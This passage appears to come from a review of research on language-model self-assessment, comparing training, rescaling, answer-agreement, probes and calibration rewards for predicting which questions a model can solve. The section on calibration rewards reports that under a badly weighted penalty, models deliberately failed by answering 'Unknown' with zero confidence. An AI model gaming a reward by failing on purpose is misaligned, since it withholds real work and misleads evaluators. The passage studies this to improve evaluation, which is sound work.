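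The difference is clearer in predictions about time. People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, while the models in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's study mostly overestimated it. In an earlier part of the study, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave estimates three to four times longer for a skilled professional than for themselves. This suggests that they weren't just repeating human working times from their training data, but expected to be faster than people and underestimated how much faster.

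## Ways to make model self-assessment more accurate

The studies so far mostly tested models as released. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the overconfidence through training. They taught six open-weight models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to read a question and choose whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger model. With prompting alone, every model they tested, including some from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 families, still chose to solve more mathematics questions than it answered correctly.

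### Training a model to solve or delegate

Yang and colleagues first tested what each model could do by having it answer every training question five times. They labeled a mathematics question "solve" if the model answered it correctly at least once. For science questions, they required at least three correct answers because the questions were multiple-choice and the model could guess correctly. They labeled all other questions "delegate".

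They then compared two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce a target response. The target was either the label alone or an explanation followed by the label, with the explanation written by the model itself or by a stronger one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own explanation and decision 16 times for each question. A response scores +1 if its decision matches the label and −1 if it doesn't, and training makes higher-scoring responses more likely.

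If a model makes the same decision in all 16 responses to a question, every response earns the same reward, so reinforcement learning cannot improve the decision. The Qwen models chose "solve" almost every time, so their training began with the few questions on which they had made both decisions. After training without this warm-up, Qwen3-8B chose "solve" for 484 of the 490 mathematics test questions.

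The main measure of success is macro F1. For the decision "solve", precision is the share of the questions a model chose to solve that it really could solve, and recall is the share of solvable questions that it chose to solve. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "solve" and the F1 for "delegate". Suppose a model can solve 75 of 100 questions and always chooses "solve". It makes the right decision 75% of the time, and its F1 for "solve" is 0.86. But its F1 for "delegate" is zero, so its macro F1 is only 0.43.

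Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's macro F1 from 0.51 to 0.80 in mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science.

### Testing the model again after training

Training a model to judge its own abilities can change those abilities. Yang and colleagues therefore gave each trained model five new attempts at every test question and compared its decisions with the results. They also measured how much of its original accuracy each model had kept.

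Models trained on labels without explanations kept an average of 33.7% of their original performance in mathematics and 19.9% in science. The loss in mathematics varied widely by model, with OLMo2-7B keeping 2.1% and Qwen3-8B keeping 89.2%. Adding explanations to the labels raised the averages to between 82.6% and 90.5%, and models trained with reinforcement learning kept about 100%.

As Qwen3-4B trained on bare science labels, it was learning which questions it used to be able to solve, so its decisions increasingly matched the original labels but became less accurate about its current abilities. Anyone who checked only those labels would have missed this decline.

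An average can stay the same while a model improves on some questions and gets worse on others. After reinforcement learning, 4.5% of the mathematics and coding questions switched between "solve" and "delegate". About 5.4% would switch by chance if an unchanged model repeated the five attempts, so there is no sign of offsetting gains and losses.

### Why a correct average is not enough

After fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions and was able to solve 81.8%. Although these rates are close, only 79.0% of its decisions about which questions to solve were right. Choosing "solve" every time would have been right for 81.8% of the questions.

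These figures imply that the model wrongly chose to solve about 10.8% of the questions and wrongly delegated about 10.2%, so the two kinds of error roughly cancelled out. It could have solved more than half of the questions it delegated. The version trained with reinforcement learning made the right decision 87.8% of the time.

### What the trained models had learned

The mathematics questions came from three sources, ranging in difficulty from school word problems to competition problems. A model could score well by attempting the school problems and delegating the competition ones, without judging any individual question. Yang and colleagues tested this by shuffling the decisions among questions from the same source, which lowered Qwen3-4B's macro F1 from 0.80 to an average of 0.70. Roughly two thirds of its improvement over the untrained model could therefore have come from treating the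 sources differently, while the rest required distinguishing between questions from the same source.

A model could also learn which questions are hard for language models in general, which is mostly what Blandfort and Pawar found in untrained self-descriptions. Yang and colleagues checked this on 722 coding problems by measuring the success rate of an unrelated model, OLMoE. After they controlled for OLMoE's success rate, the trained models' decisions still correlated at 0.22 to 0.32 with the models' own success rates. When they instead controlled for the models' own success rates, the decisions correlated with OLMoE's at only 0.04 to 0.09. So the models had learned something about themselves in particular, though not much.

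The models had trained only on mathematics or science questions, so the coding problems also tested transfer. Science training raised Qwen3-4B's macro F1 on coding from 0.41 to 0.63. But the model still chose to solve 89% of the problems and solved 68% on a single attempt, so much of the overconfidence remained. Transfer from mathematics to science was weaker. On science questions, the version trained on mathematics had a macro F1 of 0.51, compared with 0.64 for the version trained on science.

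### Delegating to a stronger model

Letting a model choose which questions to pass to a larger one is useful if it chooses the right ones. On 490 mathematics questions, Qwen3-4B alone answered 69% correctly, and the much larger Qwen3-235B answered 86%. When the trained Qwen3-4B chose which questions to pass on, it passed on only 73, and the pair answered 80% correctly. Passing on 73 questions at random would have given 72%.

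However, a small model can predict its own failures accurately and still delegate badly, because the large model may fail on the same questions. In a science test, the small model, Qwen3-1.7B, failed on 49.1% of questions. The large model, Qwen3-32B, also failed on 19.2% of the questions, so it could help with only 29.9%. If the small model had predicted its failures perfectly and delegated all of those questions, about 39% of the delegations would have been useless.

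Yang and colleagues therefore tried a different reward. The reward for solving a problem was the small model's chance of success, and the reward for delegating it was the large model's chance minus a penalty. Delegating gave a higher reward only when it raised the chance of success by more than the penalty. The resulting policies beat all the practical alternatives in the test, but a small model trained this way has to learn about the large model too, and would probably need retraining whenever someone replaced the large model.

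### Rescaling stated confidence

A much cheaper option is to leave the model alone and correct its numbers. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven small models for an answer and a confidence, then used 200 marked questions per test to fit a correction. One standard method, Platt scaling, is

corrected confidence = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

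where c is the stated confidence, logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)), and σ is the S-shaped function that turns the result back into a probability. The marked questions determine a and b.

On school science questions, this cut Gemma3-1B's calibration error (ECE) from 0.687 to 0.030. Temperature scaling, a simpler method that only divides the logit by a constant, got it no lower than 0.262, because it can pull a confidence of 95% down towards 50% but never below, and the model was right only 25.5% of the time. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that Platt scaling similarly cut Llama-3.2-3B's ECE on factual questions from 0.568 to 0.008.

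The corrected confidence scores match accuracy on average but are no better at picking out errors. Platt scaling kept the answers in the same order of confidence, so Gemma3-1B's AUROC stayed at 0.516, barely above chance. Shen also asked whether the models could answer some questions alone with a guaranteed error rate below 20%, passing the rest to a person. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test qualified, and none qualified at 10%. This was partly because there were few marked questions. A model that gets 16 of 200 wrong has an observed error rate of 8%, but its true rate could easily be 12%.

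A correction that suits one set of questions also may not suit another. Temperature scaling turned a stated 90% from Qwen2.5-7B into 91% on the school science questions but into 56% on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. In mathematics, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) likewise found that corrections transferred unevenly between datasets and between models. Giving some marked examples more weight can sometimes account for a change in the mix of questions. But *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) explains that this works only if the marked examples cover the new kinds of question and each kind is still as hard as before.

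### Agreement across repeated answers

A model that keeps giving the same answer is more likely to be right than one whose answers vary. Measuring agreement needs no training and no marked answers, except to choose a cutoff. Yang and colleagues compared it with other methods on Qwen3-4B:

| Method | Macro F1, mathematics | Macro F1, science | What the model must write first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solve | 0.43 | 0.41 | Nothing |
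| Prompted, without training | 0.51 | 0.42 | A short assessment |
| Stated confidence in an answer | 0.59 | 0.57 | One answer |
| Least likely word or word fragment in an answer | 0.76 | 0.58 | One full solution |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.78 | 0.75 | Five full solutions |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 0.64 | A short assessment |

In science, agreement among a model's answers was clearly better than reinforcement learning. The scoring rule probably helped, since a science question counted as solvable only if at least three of five answers were correct, which is unlikely when a model's answers are scattered. But five full solutions used far more tokens (words or word fragments) than the assessment, which averaged about 150 to 185.

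The bigger danger is a model that makes the same mistake every time. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 graduate students collected 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 for each question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, the full GPT-4.1's answers reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini's answers were less consistent but slightly more accurate. On 28% of the questions, every student who ran the test got consistent but mostly wrong answers from GPT-4.1.

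GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and doesn't reason at length before answering, but reasoning may not fix the problem. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares the same models with and without reasoning and finds that reasoning makes wrong answers more uniform. It also tests seven ways of weighting answers by confidence, on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote.

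### Probes of internal activations

As a language model reads a question, it computes numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model will succeed. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) did this for open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using activations from after the model had read the question but before it wrote anything. Probes trained on trivia also worked on other tests of knowledge, and they predicted success better than the models' stated confidence did.

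Success is harder to predict when a task involves reasoning. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) notes that this kind of probe works less well for mathematics. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), the simplest probe had an AUROC of only 0.64 when the open model GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length, though a more flexible one reached 0.76. Probes can also pick up trivial features of the prompt. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) had to subtract the effect of prompt length, because length alone predicted success on coding problems better than chance.

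A probe leaves the model's abilities intact, whereas fine-tuning can damage them. But in a separate set of runs with Qwen3-4B, Yang and colleagues got a lower macro F1 from a probe than from reinforcement learning, with 0.71 against 0.85 in mathematics and 0.56 against 0.67 in science. Probes also require access to activations, which outsiders don't normally have for commercial models. And a probe doesn't change the answer the model gives when a user asks how confident it is.

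### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning can also reward the confidence a model states after answering. Rewarding only correct answers encourages confident guessing, because a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge and a confident mistake costs nothing extra. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score:

reward = v − (q − v)²

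Here v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is highest when q equals p, where it is p². With a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 100% earns 0.20. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula by averaging over users with every possible tolerance for error.

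Trained this way on questions that require combining several passages of text, Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 0.37 and 63.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so unlike rescaling, the training improved discrimination. On six other datasets, ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still a large error. The model wrote more than twice as much text per question, much of it analysis of its own uncertainty. Damani and colleagues also found that weighting votes by this trained confidence beat a plain majority vote, so the 280 combinations may have failed mainly because they used untrained confidence.

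The balance between the two parts of the reward matters a great deal. If the penalty counts double, the best average reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns exactly zero, so the model does better by failing on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that this really happens. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on similar questions, some with key passages missing, and got these accuracies:

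| Questions | Reward for correctness only | With the penalty | With the penalty doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 42.5% | 41.8% | 23.2% |
| Hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% |

When training penalized miscalibration but did not reward correctness, accuracy fell to almost zero. Under badly designed rewards, some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A model that is always wrong and always reports zero confidence is perfectly calibrated, so evaluators should also check accuracy when calibration improves.

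### Feedback about past failures

Telling a model how its earlier attempts turned out requires no training and works with commercial models. The best evidence on whether this helps is still Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, in which some models learned to turn down more work but became only slightly better at telling which jobs they could do.

That is about what one would expect from so little feedback. Nine results can lower a model's estimate of how often it succeeds, but they contain little information about which of many kinds of problem it fails at. The labels that Yang and colleagues used also record past successes and failures, but they cover more than 2,000 questions. Feedback within a conversation is also lost when the conversation ends, unless the harness saves it.

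### From one question to a whole dimension

Even the best of these methods makes only narrow predictions, such as whether a 4-billion-parameter model can solve a particular mathematics problem. None of the training studies used a model with more than 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the leading systems of 2026. Within the Qwen family, macro F1 after reinforcement learning fell with model size, from 0.80 for the smallest model to 0.75 for the largest in mathematics and from 0.67 to 0.57 in science. This doesn't prove that larger models are worse at assessing themselves, because they fail less often, which makes their failures harder to identify.

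The training also needs tasks with answers that someone can mark as right or wrong. Comforting a grieving friend has no answer key, and a model trained on people's ratings of its attempts would learn to predict those ratings rather than how well it did. Social cognition is one of the ten abilities in Burnell and colleagues' framework, so a complete profile has to include such tasks.

For abilities with checkable answers, a model can be rated by asking it about many questions and counting how often it chooses "solve", but the count depends heavily on the mix of questions. The Qwen3-4B version that could solve 81.8% of questions chose "solve" for 82.4%, including about 88% of those it could solve and 59% of those it couldn't. At the same rates, it would choose "solve" for about 73% of questions on a harder test where it could solve only half.

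A better rating would use questions with known demand levels and find the level at which the model chooses "solve" half the time. That level would be a self-reported version of Zhou and colleagues' ability score, which testers could compare with the measured one. Some evidence suggests this could work. On Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems that Qwen3-4B had not trained on, the share it chose to solve fell from 90.7% in the easiest group to 5.8% in the hardest.

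The self-reported and measured scores would have to define success in the same way. If a question is labeled "solve" when at least one of five attempts is correct, a model with only a 13% chance of success on a single attempt has an even chance of earning that label. If the S-shaped curve has a slope of 1, a model trained on those labels would rate itself 1.9 levels above its single-attempt ability even if it predicted them perfectly. A percentile would also require human results on the same questions.

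Finally, testers would have to check the self-ratings against marked questions from every part of the dimension, and repeat the check after each model update. Shen needed 200 marked questions for each test because cutoffs from one test did not carry over to another. At that rate, the 63 tasks in Zhou and colleagues' battery would need 12,600. Their outside predictor, which estimates success from a question's demands, also needs marked results. But with 12,600 marked answers, testers could calculate the model's ability directly, without using self-ratings.
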